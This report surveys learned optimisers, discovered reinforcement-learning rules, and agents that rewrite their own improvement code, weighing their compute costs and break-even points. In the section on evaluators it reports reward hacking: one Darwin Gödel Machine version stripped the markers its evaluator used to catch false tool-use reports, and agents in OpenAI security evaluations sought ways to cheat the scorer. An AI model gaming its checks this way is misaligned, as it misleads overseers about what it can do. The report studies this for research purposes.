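A learned optimiser replaces the update rule with a small neural network that takes in gradients and outputs changes to the model's weights. The network's own weights are set using two loops. The inner loop uses the optimiser to train a model, and the outer loop adjusts the optimiser according to how well that model turned out. In this report's terms, training the model is the base-level problem, the optimiser is the solver and the outer loop is the improver.

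The outer loop takes a lot of compute because it gets so little information from each training run. In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google made small random changes to the optimiser's weights, used the altered versions to train models from start to finish, and moved the weights towards the versions that ended with a lower loss. Doing this for a single task could produce an excellent optimiser for it, but the training would use far more compute than the optimiser saved. They therefore trained one optimiser on a huge variety of small tasks, hoping that the compute saved by all its later users would justify the training.

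### VeLO

VeLO's training tasks included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimisers. Training took about four weeks on between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. The resulting optimiser has no step size to tune. The user specifies only the number of training steps, and the optimiser sets its own schedule.

Metz and colleagues first tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough to finish within an hour on one chip. They compared it with 15 hand-designed optimisers, trying 15 step sizes for each. VeLO beat all of them on every task. Adam took more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss on about half the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14%. They also compared VeLO with a stronger baseline, NAdamW, a flexible relative of Adam, trying 1,000 combinations of its settings per task. A single run of VeLO still did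 better on over 85% of the tasks.

These tasks resembled the ones VeLO had trained on. On five of six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks, VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs. It did worse on models with more than about 500 million parameters (weights), on runs longer than 200,000 steps, and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot stood still instead of learning to walk. An 8-billion-parameter language model did worse with VeLO than with an untuned standard optimiser, even though VeLO used four times as much data at each step. Few of VeLO's training tasks had involved models even 5% as large as the 500-million-parameter limit.

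### Was it worth 4,000 TPU-months?

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested VeLO on four MLCommons tasks: predicting clicks on adverts, reconstructing medical scans, classifying photographs and predicting properties of molecules. They compared it with five hand-designed optimisers at default settings. Each optimiser had to reach a target score within a time limit on the training data and on validation data, which the model doesn't train on.

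| Optimiser | Training targets reached (of 4) | Validation targets reached (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 | 1 |
| NAdamW | 2 | 2 |
| NAdam | 1 | 0 |
| Two older methods | 0 | 0 |
| VeLO | 1 | 3 |

VeLO reached only one training target, and took 42% longer than Adam to do so. When Rezk and colleagues gave VeLO a step count that was 75% of the real one, it reached a different training target and missed the first, so the step count it is given is in effect a setting that needs tuning.

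VeLO did better on validation targets than the paper's overall verdict suggests, reaching more of them than any competitor. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this is because some of the models were overfitting, so further training improved their scores on the training data but made them worse on new data. VeLO takes longer over each step (39% longer on the click task, by their timings), so it fitted fewer steps into the time limit and may have gained from stopping sooner, a benefit a user could also get by stopping Adam early. When every optimiser got the same number of steps, VeLO's validation score for speed fell from 0.71 to 0.39, below Adam's 0.50, on a scale where 1 means fastest on every task.

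The disagreement matters because VeLO needs a great deal of use to repay its training. Four thousand TPU-months are about 2.9 million chip-hours. Suppose every later problem takes one hour per run with a hand-designed optimiser, the longest that any of the 83 test tasks was meant to take. The break-even point then depends on what VeLO replaces:

| Alternative to VeLO | Chip-hours saved per problem | Problems needed to break even |
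|---|---|---|
| One Adam run with a known step size, if VeLO is four times faster | 0.75 | 3.9 million |
| 15 Adam runs to find the step size, if VeLO is four times faster | 14.75 | 198,000 |
| 1,000 NAdamW runs, if one VeLO run of equal length does as well | 999 | 2,900 |

The last row favours VeLO, because few people would try 1,000 settings. Metz and colleagues also tested a fixed list of ten good settings, which did much better than adjusting only the step size. If untuned Adam is faster, as Rezk and colleagues found for the training targets, VeLO never breaks even on that measure.

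Large jobs could in principle make up sooner for the compute used to train VeLO. If VeLO saved a company 10% of its training compute, it would break even on work that would otherwise take 40,000 TPU-months. But most of that work would probably be on models well above 500 million parameters, where VeLO does badly.

Google has released VeLO for anyone to use, so someone choosing an optimiser today can ignore the 4,000 TPU-months it took to train. VeLO is worth trying on a small task like those it was trained on, even if training it wasn't worth the money for Google.

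### Cheaper learned optimisers

More recent learned optimisers take very little compute to train. In *Celo2* (2026), Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky trained one in 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), using four image tasks with pictures eight pixels wide. The optimiser then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, a million times larger than anything in its training, and outperformed both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. On a photograph-classification task it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On Atari games it only matched AdamW.

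Moudgil and colleagues got this result partly by having the optimiser learn less. Unlike VeLO, Celo2 needs the user to set the step size, and they tried seven values on most test tasks. They rescale its output to prevent very large changes. They also add a mathematical operation from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser, and use AdamW to update some of the weights. Both additions improved the results, so the learned part doesn't fully explain why Celo2 beat AdamW. Celo2 was competitive with Muon on a smaller language model.

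The 4.5 hours cover only the final training run. Before that, Moudgil and colleagues compared versions of the design by how well each trained a 30-million-parameter language model. They trained the final optimiser only on tiny images, but they already knew which versions worked for language, which may be one reason it carried over so well.

If Celo2 shortened a 90-hour job by 5%, that job alone would save enough compute to make up for training Celo2. But the operation Celo2 borrows from Muon makes each step take about 1.3 times as long, so Celo2 has to cut the number of steps by more than 23% to save any time. A version without this operation runs as fast as Adam but gives worse results.

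*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports a similar degree of transfer. Its optimisers were also trained on four simple image tasks and beat a strong AdamW baseline on much larger vision and language models.

An outside test was less favourable to Celo2. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, compared it with their own learned optimiser, which they had trained for 0.87 GPU-hours on networks with fewer than 9,000 weights. Across 12 unseen tasks in language, vision and graph data, their optimiser did 5.3% better on average than an untuned Adam. VeLO did 4.5% better than Adam, and Celo2 did 6% worse. The test used fixed step sizes for Celo2 instead of tuning them for each task, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results, but it shows how much those results depended on tuning.

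The lead over Adam also shrank once Choi and colleagues tuned the competing optimisers. Tuned stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a much older method than Adam, did 3.7% better than untuned Adam, and the learned optimiser beat it by only about 1.5%. On the vision task, tuned AdamW was more accurate than the learned optimiser, at 33.5% compared with 31.2%, but finding its settings took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours. That was nearly nine times the GPU time needed to train the learned optimiser once for all 12 tasks. In this experiment the learned optimiser mostly saved tuning effort, and its models were not much better than tuning would have produced.

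VeLO had the highest accuracy on the vision task, at 35.2%. Its training had included the same kind of model and the same image dataset.

Choi and colleagues also report that their optimiser matched Adam on a language model with 110 million parameters. This result is weak evidence, because neither optimiser seems to have trained the model properly. Both runs ended with a loss of 7.41, while a much smaller model of the same type got below 3.5.

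### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

Researchers have also automated the design of learning rules for agents, which are programs that act in an environment and learn from rewards. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as estimating how much reward a situation will bring. A later Google DeepMind project, published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), went much further.

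In this project, each agent chooses actions and also makes predictions whose meaning nobody has specified. A second neural network, shared by all the agents, defines the loss they are trained to reduce, and so determines both how they act and what they learn to predict. Hundreds of agents train in parallel in different environments. The outer loop then calculates how to change the shared network to improve the agents' performance. The shared network starts out random, so at first the agents follow a random learning rule.

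The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it unchanged on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games with different visuals and controls. They then added both collections to the discovery process, which produced a second rule, Disco103. Because those games could no longer be used to test the new rule, they tried both rules on three others (Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban). Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several difficult benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents with far more parameters and data than those used in discovery, and they improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied. Some of the predictions anticipated large rewards and changes in the agent's own behaviour.

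Many people could benefit from the discovery, because DeepMind has released Disco103 and its code for free. But making a rule more general by adding environments takes more compute, so more people must use the rule before it saves as much compute as its discovery took.

This kind of transfer is unusual. In *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) observes that most systems that learn how to learn adapt quickly to tasks like those they trained on but generalise poorly to very different ones, whereas rules designed by people work across a wide range. According to Kirsch, such systems can be made more general by building in structure from hand-designed methods or by training on more varied data. VeLO relied mostly on variety and Celo2 on structure. DeepMind's rule combined them, since the agents still learn by reducing a loss, as in ordinary training. As recently as 2025, Goldie, Wang and colleagues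 complained in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* of a severe lack of comparisons between methods for discovering such rules.

### Optimising a prompt optimiser

With language models, developers can optimise an optimiser without training any weights. A developer can build a program from several calls to a language model, each with its own prompt, and have a second model rewrite those prompts to raise the program's score. This second model is an optimiser, and it also works from a prompt. Xu and colleagues added a third model, which rewrites the optimiser's prompt to suit a particular kind of task and then looks for good combinations of optimisers. They used the cheap GPT-4o-mini for the program, GPT-4o for most of the optimisers, and the more expensive o1 for the top level.

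Their system, metaTextGrad, averaged 53% on four tests, compared with 47% for the best alternative. All of the gain came from two of them:

| Test | metaTextGrad | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 65% | 58% |
| Completing sequences of brackets | 37% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 40% | 42% |
| Abstract algebra | 71% | 77% |

On all four sets of validation questions, which the system used to choose among candidates, metaTextGrad scored highest. Its lead in science and algebra disappeared on new questions, as one would expect after choosing the best of several candidates on small samples. The algebra test had only 40 questions, so the six-point deficit there amounts to two or three answers.

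The top level uses few tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to propose a change to the optimiser, but finding out whether the change helps takes a whole run of optimisation, much as in Mercer and Sampson's work. In one round on the algebra task, the program used about 400,000 tokens, the optimiser 100,000 and the top level 2,500. Most of the program's and optimiser's tokens go into testing the top level's proposals.

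On the bracket task, the optimised program cost $0.44 and got 37% right. GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt cost $0.14 and got 5% right, while the larger GPT-4o cost $0.52 and got 18%. The optimised program therefore cost less than half as much per correct answer as either. These figures seem to cover only running the programs, so savings from later use would have to cover the cost of the search.

How long an adapted optimiser stays useful depends partly on how often the developer changes models. On the bracket task, adapting the optimiser raised the score from 16% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini. Almost all of that advantage disappeared when Xu and colleagues used the adapted optimiser with Claude 3 Haiku, where it scored 35%, compared with 34% for the original optimiser. In another test, an optimiser adapted to the science questions scored 77% on algebra, six points more than the one adapted to algebra.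 That may be real transfer, but with 40 questions it could easily be chance.

Xu and colleagues wrote the top level's instructions themselves and never had the system revise them. VeLO's outer loop was also designed by hand. Both projects produced new solvers but left the improver unchanged, so neither tested recursive self-improvement. Experiments with agents that edit their own code come closer to testing it.

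### The price of finding out

The main obstacle for VeLO was the compute needed to train it. When an optimiser takes only one or five hours to train, finding out whether it works on a new problem may take more work than the training. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no optimiser can be better on every possible problem, and the experiments give no reliable way to predict where one will fail.

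Suppose a laboratory's training runs take 100 GPU-hours with a well-tuned AdamW, and a learned optimiser saves ten hours when it works. When it fails, the laboratory has to start again with AdamW. If the failure becomes obvious only after ten hours, the optimiser has to work on more than half of problems to be worth trying. If a two-hour trial reveals the failure, the threshold falls to one in six. VeLO's users can't always rely on a short trial, because VeLO often lowers the loss sharply just before the end of training and can look worse than its rivals until then.

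Whether the learned optimiser is worth trying depends as much on how well AdamW is tuned as on the length of the trial. If better tuning of AdamW would have saved eight of the ten hours, the learned optimiser saves only two more, and with a two-hour trial it again has to work on more than half of the problems to be worthwhile. The laboratory could avoid most of this risk if its next job closely resembled the last one, but then it would probably already have good settings for AdamW.

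## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure

An AI agent that writes code can rewrite the procedure that improves it, unlike a learned optimiser such as VeLO, which can't change the process that trained it. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts, memory and tools around the model. The scaffold controls how the agent works on a task and can also contain the procedure for improving the scaffold, so one program can both solve tasks and improve itself.

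Most experiments follow the same loop. A program picks one version of the agent, and a language model with fixed weights edits that version's scaffold. An evaluator, usually a set of test problems, scores the result. The program keeps the versions that work and picks again. People can run these agents because they rely on test scores instead of the proof that the original Gödel machine would have needed before each rewrite.

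### Agents that improve their own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024) built an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. It starts with a short improver, which takes any program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new improver by the average score of the programs it produced for a set of sample tasks.

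STOP found better improvers when it used GPT-4, including some that used well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms. The same procedure made the improvers worse when it used the weaker GPT-3.5, so the outcome depended on how well the model could write an improver.

As in Mercer and Sampson's work, testing the top level takes a lot of computation. If an improver tries five versions of a program for each of ten sample tasks, scoring the improver takes 50 program tests.

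The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues published in 2025, applies the loop to agents that fix software. It keeps an archive of every version that still works. It usually picks a high-scoring version, but sometimes picks a weaker one because a later improvement may build on it. The chosen version then edits its own code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and had begun to make several attempts at a bug and choose among them.

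The developers also ran two reduced versions of the DGM. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so the improver never changed, and the score reached 39%. In the other, each new version replaced the last, with no archive, and the score reached 23%. Thus 19 of the 30 points gained did not require changing the improver, and removing the archive lowered the score more than keeping the improver unchanged did. The other 11 points may have come from agents getting better at editing agents, but a run took about two weeks and $22,000, so it is hard to repeat runs often enough to rule out luck.

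Whether such a run breaks even depends on what a fixed bug is worth. If each fix saves $50 of an engineer's time, the better agent saves an extra $15 per bug it attempts, and the run pays for itself after about 1,470 bugs. If making several attempts adds $5 in computing costs per bug, the run breaks even after 2,200.

The DGM could edit only part of its improvement procedure. A hand-written step, which the agent couldn't edit, set the agent's next improvement task based on the test results. The DGM could still get better at improving itself, because editing a coding agent is a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code.

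### Choosing which version to build on

Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that good agents often do not have good descendants, contrary to the assumption behind the DGM's preference for high-scoring versions. An agent may score well because of a trick that leaves little room for further changes, while a lower-scoring one may have code that is easy to build on.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores a version by the combined results of its family, meaning the version and all its descendants. Suppose version A solves 12 of 20 test problems and its descendants solve 24 of 60. Its family has solved 36 of 80, or 45%. Version B solves only 10 of 20, but its descendants solve 39 of 60, so its family has solved 49 of 80, or 61%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to build on B, whereas the DGM would be more likely to build on A if both had the same number of offspring.

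The best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench problems (56.7%), only two more than the DGM's best agent (53.3%). The saving in computing is more convincing, since the new method used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231. The weights, test problems and selection rule all stayed fixed during each run. Because the selection rule is part of the improver, it was people rather than the agents who improved the improver here.

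### Carrying an improver over to a new task

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the DGM's hand-written step. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a solver and an improver, and the improver can edit the whole program, including itself. Adding a second improver to edit the first would leave nothing able to change the second, as in Dietterich and Bennett's tower.

The first hyperagent was deliberately plain. Its solver made a single call to a language model, and its improver had a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It could see earlier test results and knew how many rounds were left. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. In one, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it had to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median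 test scores from five runs:

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagent with a fixed improver | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagent without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| DGM as built for coding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DGM adapted to each task by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Accepting nearly every paper would have been right about half the time, which means that much of the rise to 0.71 came from learning how to submit an answer. The hyperagent's lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task. Its clear benefit was that nobody had to adapt the improver by hand.

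On coding, where the DGM needs no adaptation, the two systems did about equally well. The hyperagent's score on Polyglot, a multi-language programming test, rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the DGM's had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The more direct test of the improver used a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, judging candidates by their descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. A candidate's growth score was the average improvement of its descendants over it, with each improvement multiplied by 0.6 for every generation between the two. If a hyperagent scored 0.40, its child 0.50 and its two grandchildren 0.60 and 0.70, its growth score would be (0.06 + 0.072 + 0.108)/3 = 0.08.

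The researchers then stopped the improver from changing itself, gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders, and measured the gain in test score. To test the effects of the hyperagent's solver and improver separately, they also carried over only one of them and used the original version of the other.

| Carried over | Median gain | Gains in the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
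| Solver only | 0.10 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Improver only | 0.62 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

The improver accounts for nearly all of the benefit, because the old and new improvers started with the same solver and had the same number of rounds. A rising score in a single run isn't enough to establish this. The improvers from the hand-adapted DGM produced no gains on the new task, so whatever they had learned was specific to the old tasks.

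The successful improvers had added several aids to their own code, including a record of every version's scores and notes on what had worked. One improver found that its paper reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After it corrected this, accuracy rose to 63%. None of these aids involves mathematics, which is probably why they were useful for a new task.

The gain is large partly because the starting point was very weak. The original solver again scored zero because of its answer format. A competent programmer would have fixed the format in the first round, but the original improver mostly failed to do so in 50 rounds. With four possible grades, random guessing in the right format would score about 0.25, and the carried-over improvers did much better than that.

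The advantage also shrank over time. When Zhang and colleagues let the improvers change themselves for 200 rounds, runs that began with a carried-over hyperagent reached 0.64 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier training may have given the hyperagent only a head start.

A head start can still save more tokens than it took to produce. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a round of editing takes 0.33 million tokens and testing a grader takes 0.11 million, so 50 rounds take 22 million and 200 rounds take 88 million. If a run from scratch needs all 200 rounds to reach the level that a run with the carried-over improver reaches in 50, the improver saves 66 million tokens per task. Producing it took about 84 million, so the total savings would exceed that on the second new task. This would happen sooner if the paper reviewer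 and robot rewards from the earlier run were useful in themselves, and later if runs from scratch need fewer than 200 rounds.

The rule for choosing which version to edit stayed outside the hyperagent's control in these experiments. It gives each version the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where s is the version's score, m is the average score of the best three versions, and n is the number of working offspring it already has. A version that scores exactly m and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. A version that scores 0.1 more but already has two offspring gets 0.24, so the loop is about half as likely to pick it.

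In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagent rewrite this rule, starting from random choice. In every run it soon arrived at formulas in the same family as UCT, the multi-armed bandit method that Go programs use. The average test score was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the hyperagent's own rules and 0.53 with the hand-written rule. The differences were not statistically significant, and there is no sign that the hyperagent improved on existing human designs.

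The language model, the test problems and the evaluator stayed fixed, and progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. They also note that rounds are an imperfect measure of effort, because a changed improver can make more calls to the language model in each round.

### Adding a level above the improver

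MetaRSI, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, changes a model's weights as well as its scaffold. It has three tools for improving an agent: one turns the agent's own attempts at problems into training examples, one edits the scaffold, and one trains the model. A scheduler chooses which tool to use next and can rewrite the tools' instructions. After each full round of improvement, which has a fixed budget, a "meta agent" rewrites the scheduler's instructions, but nothing rewrites the meta agent. The model being improved also performs every role in the process, so no stronger model supplies the ideas.

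MetaRSI retests the agent after every change to its scaffold or weights and collects new training examples before it trains the model, because examples from before the change no longer reflect what the agent does. Tan and colleagues argue that this repeated measuring limits how fast a system can improve more than the changes themselves do.

MetaRSI was tested on a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with two coding tests, a set of difficult science questions and a set of competition mathematics problems. In the first term, the average score rose by 10.9 points, from 40 to 51. The best single tool gained 6.6 points on the same budget, and using all three tools in a fixed order gained 7.3.

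To test the meta agent, Tan and colleagues split the second term into two branches. Both began with the agent from the end of the first term and had the same budget. One used the original scheduler and tools, and the other used the versions that had been revised since. The original improver gained 4.9 points and the revised one gained 7.2. They then extended both branches to five terms:

| | Original improver | Revised improver |
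|---|---|---|
| Gain in term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total gain over five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |
| Terms needed to gain 20 points | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| First term with a gain of 1.5 points or less | 4 | 5 |

These figures are averages over five runs. The revised improver did better on all four tests in term 2, but some of the tests are small. The improver's largest lead, 3.3 points in mathematics, amounts to two problems out of 60.

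The revised improver reached a 20-point gain 1.5 terms sooner, but the equal budgets in the comparison exclude the meta agent's budget, which Tan and colleagues recorded separately. The meta agent works once after each term and had made two updates by then. The extra level was worthwhile only if those updates together used less than 1.5 terms' worth of budget, or three quarters of a term each. Each update involves reading a term's record and rewriting some instructions, which should use far less budget than a term that includes training a model. The extra level was therefore probably worthwhile, but the published comparison doesn't prove it.

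Later updates have smaller potential benefits. By the fifth term, the revised improver gained only 0.7 points more than the original did in its own. Even an update that takes few resources may not be worth making at that stage.

Both branches levelled off well below the maximum test score, with the better agent averaging about 66% after five terms. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that such a loop can only rearrange and reinforce what the model can already do, and that anything else has to come from outside, such as from a document, an expert or an instrument. They also count the evaluator's verdicts as outside information, which makes the claim weaker than it sounds. For example, programs have learned to play Go better than any person by playing against themselves, with only the rules and the results of the games coming from outside.

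Six stronger models showed the same pattern when MetaRSI edited only their scaffolds. Their average score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, started at 80.0% and rose by 7.3 points in the first term, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third. The models' closeness to the maximum score doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because the share of remaining failures removed also fell, from 37% in the first term to 22% in the second and 12% in the third.

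### Positive recursive gain

Progress can slow down even when a new improver is better than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) accounts for this with a criterion called "positive recursive gain". A round of improvement meets it if the old system helped to produce the new one, and the new one can make either a comparable further improvement with less work or a larger one with the same work and information. Sunehag reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a chain of systems in which every step meets this criterion.

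A test for recursive gain has to measure each agent's improvement over its own starting score. Suppose an agent that solves 50% of problems takes 100 hours to produce one that solves 60%. If the new agent then takes 80 hours to produce one that solves 70%, that is a positive recursive gain, provided the two ten-point steps are comparable. Showing that the new agent can reach 65% faster than the old one would be much weaker evidence, because the new agent starts ten points closer.

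MetaRSI's second term illustrates the difference. With the same budget, the original improver gained 10.9 points in the first term and 4.9 in the second, less than half as many. Starting from the same point in the second term, the revised improver gained 7.2 points, about 1.5 times as many as the original but a third fewer than the first-term gain. If a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, the new system made a smaller improvement than the system that produced it, so it doesn't meet the criterion. If later points are harder to gain, 7.2 of them could be worth more than the first 10.9, but comparing the two steps would then require some other measure.

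Growth models describe this balance between improvers getting better and improvements getting harder. The meta agent did make the improver better, but further improvements became harder more quickly.

If the criterion required only that a new improver beat the old one from the same starting point, MetaRSI's second term would meet it. The hyperagents would too, if 50 rounds count as the same amount of work for both improvers. But neither experiment shows a chain of such gains. The hyperagent experiment compares each improver with a distant ancestor, not with the version that produced it. MetaRSI's five-term totals compare repeated updates with none, and a single good update after the first term might account for most of the difference. One could test this by making only that update and checking whether the improver falls behind one that continues to be updated.

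The earlier systems provide weaker evidence. STOP scored improvers by the quality of their programs, not by how much work they needed to produce the next improver. The DGM's 11-point advantage over its fixed-improver version is consistent with recursive gain, but the developers didn't directly test an old improver against a new one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses a different question, how to choose among versions.

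Sunehag constructs a case that meets the criterion over several rounds. A program searches an unsorted catalogue of binary words by dividing the entries according to their first bit, then their second, and so on. It keeps the groups it sets aside, so later searches can start from them. Each round makes two more words quick to find and takes less work than the last, because the program uses the index it has already built. But the series is finite, and Sunehag chose the requests to suit it.

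The length of such chains is also limited. If the first improvement takes 100 steps, and each later one of the same size takes at least one step fewer, the number of steps can fall at most 99 times before it reaches one. A longer chain has to produce larger improvements or use more information.

A system can show positive recursive gain and still lose money, because the criterion leaves out what the better improver cost to produce. Sunehag treats that as a separate calculation, similar to the break-even point but with upkeep included. If a component costs C to build, saves s in every later round and costs u per round to maintain, it pays for itself once the number of rounds exceeds

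C / (s − u).

Suppose building the component uses 60 units of resources, maintaining it uses 4 a round, and it saves 10 a round. It would break even after ten rounds, compared with six if it needed no maintenance.

When an improver adds instructions to an agent's scaffold, the model has to read them on every task. Over 100,000 tasks, a 2,000-token note adds 200 million tokens of reading. MetaRSI can instead train the behaviour the note describes into the model's weights and then delete the note. This replaces the repeated reading with one-time training, so it suits tasks that the agent will do very often.

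Upkeep can also outweigh a component's early savings. Sunehag gives the example of a component that saves one unit of work in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By round 1,000 it has saved only ten units, so upkeep of 0.02 units a round would have used 20 units, twice what it saved. An improver that keeps every tool and note it has found useful will accumulate many such components.

### What an evaluator can check

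All of these loops depend on an evaluator that can score many versions quickly. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields and sorted the fields by how people check work in them. Of these loops, 53 were in fields where people can run tests, compare answers with a key, run a simulation, or try to reproduce a published result. The other two were in robotics, which needs physical trials, and in law, where the loop covered only the narrow task of classifying criminal charges.

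Ease of checking is linked to the number of loops even among fields where models are equally able. Fields where models are more able also have more loops, but that link is no longer statistically significant after controlling for ease of checking. This counts against the explanation that people build loops where models are already good. In economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, models score between about 68% and 81% on knowledge tests, yet the only loop in these fields is the one for criminal charges.

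However, Tan and colleagues' selection criteria exaggerate the pattern. They counted a system only if it reported a numerical result on a named benchmark, and such benchmarks are most common where results are easy to check. They would have left out a law firm that improves its agents using partners' comments. The count is therefore good evidence of where researchers have published measured loops, but weaker evidence of where loops can work.

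Researchers can score a subjective task automatically by using people's past decisions as the answer key, as they did with the hyperagent that predicted paper acceptances. But this changes the task to predicting those decisions. An agent that matched every one would repeat the reviewers' mistakes, and it would get no credit for recognising a good paper that they had rejected.

Even where checking is easy, bad work can pass a test. Sunehag calls a test sound if everything that passes it meets the real goal, and complete if everything that meets the goal passes. Ordinary software tests are often complete but seldom sound, because a program that stores the right answers to the tested inputs will pass every test but fail on other inputs.

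A search for an easy way to succeed is likely to find such programs. If an honest repair takes 100 units of work and storing the answers takes ten, a loop with a limited budget will come across the stored answers first. One DGM experiment was meant to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect false reports. According to Sunehag, in security evaluations of OpenAI models in 2026, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat the scorer had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

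The usual protection is a final test that no part of the loop can see or edit. Tan and colleagues point out that, from inside a loop, the score rises in the same way whether the agent becomes more capable or the definition of success becomes easier. A hidden test can distinguish the two if it doesn't share the flaw the agent has exploited. But it doesn't stop the agent from gaming the tests used during the search, so a loop can still use most of its budget on useless versions.

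### Moving past a fixed evaluator

A test can also become too easy. Once every new version gets full marks, the loop can't use the test to choose among them. The mathematics problems in MetaRSI's experiments were hard enough for the small model, but the strongest models already solved nearly all of them, so Tan and colleagues couldn't use the problems to measure further progress.

Sunehag proves that a fixed evaluator can have an endless series of levels, each of which takes a given system more work than the last. The proof relies on an artificial construction, but some practical scores have a similar property. For example, a benchmark that measures program speed can usually distinguish between two correct programs, whereas one that only checks their answers cannot.

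The Red Queen method, from Cambridge, is an attempt to build self-improving agents that don't depend on a fixed evaluator. It is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place, an image biologists use for species that must keep evolving because their rivals do. In experiments that Sunehag cites, viruses accumulated genetic changes faster when the bacteria they infected could also evolve.

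A changing evaluator makes progress harder to measure. If an agent scores 60% on one set of problems and its successor scores 60% on a harder set, the successor is probably better, but it is unclear from the scores alone by how much. If the second set is merely different, the successor may not be better at all. MetaRSI allows the tests used during the search to change but keeps the final test fixed, so that every version has a score on the same test.

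Keeping an archive also requires more testing, because once the test changes, the old scores no longer show which version to build on. In the hyperagent experiments, testing one version on both tasks took about 0.5 million tokens. Retesting an archive of 100 versions would take about 50 million, or 60% of what the whole run used. A loop could retest only its ten most promising versions, using about five million tokens, but it would have to choose them by their old scores and might leave out a version that does badly on the old test and well on the new one.

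## Experiments on what a dollar of optimisation buys

The experiments with self-editing agents mostly compared agents with one another. A company deciding whether to use such an agent also needs to know what people could do with the same money. METR measured this in 2026 for the task of training a small language model as fast as possible. Programmers had been working on that task in public for two years.

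### The NanoGPT contest

In May 2024, programmers began the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters in the least time. That is the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Entrants must use eight H100 GPUs and reach the same loss on text the model hasn't trained on. They can change almost anything else, and they build on the code of the previous record.

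In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) estimated how much work people had put into the contest, valuing their time at $150 an hour:

| Period | Training time | Work by people | Cost of a 1% speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to just over 3 | $50,000 | $200 |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | Just over 3 minutes to 1.4 | $200,000 | $2,500 |

The early gains were cheap because entrants mostly borrowed ideas from other researchers. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records and found only one original idea among the first 20, the Muon optimiser. A third of the later records were original. The $200 figure excludes the work of developing the borrowed ideas, so the true cost of a 1% speed-up probably rose less than the table shows.

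After the jump to $2,500, the cost stayed about the same while the training time halved again. Two leading contributors told METR that their tools and intuition had improved while good ideas had become scarcer, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. In Jones's equation, this would put β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, close to zero. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. The effort figures are also rough because they come from interviews about six records and a language model's estimates for the rest.

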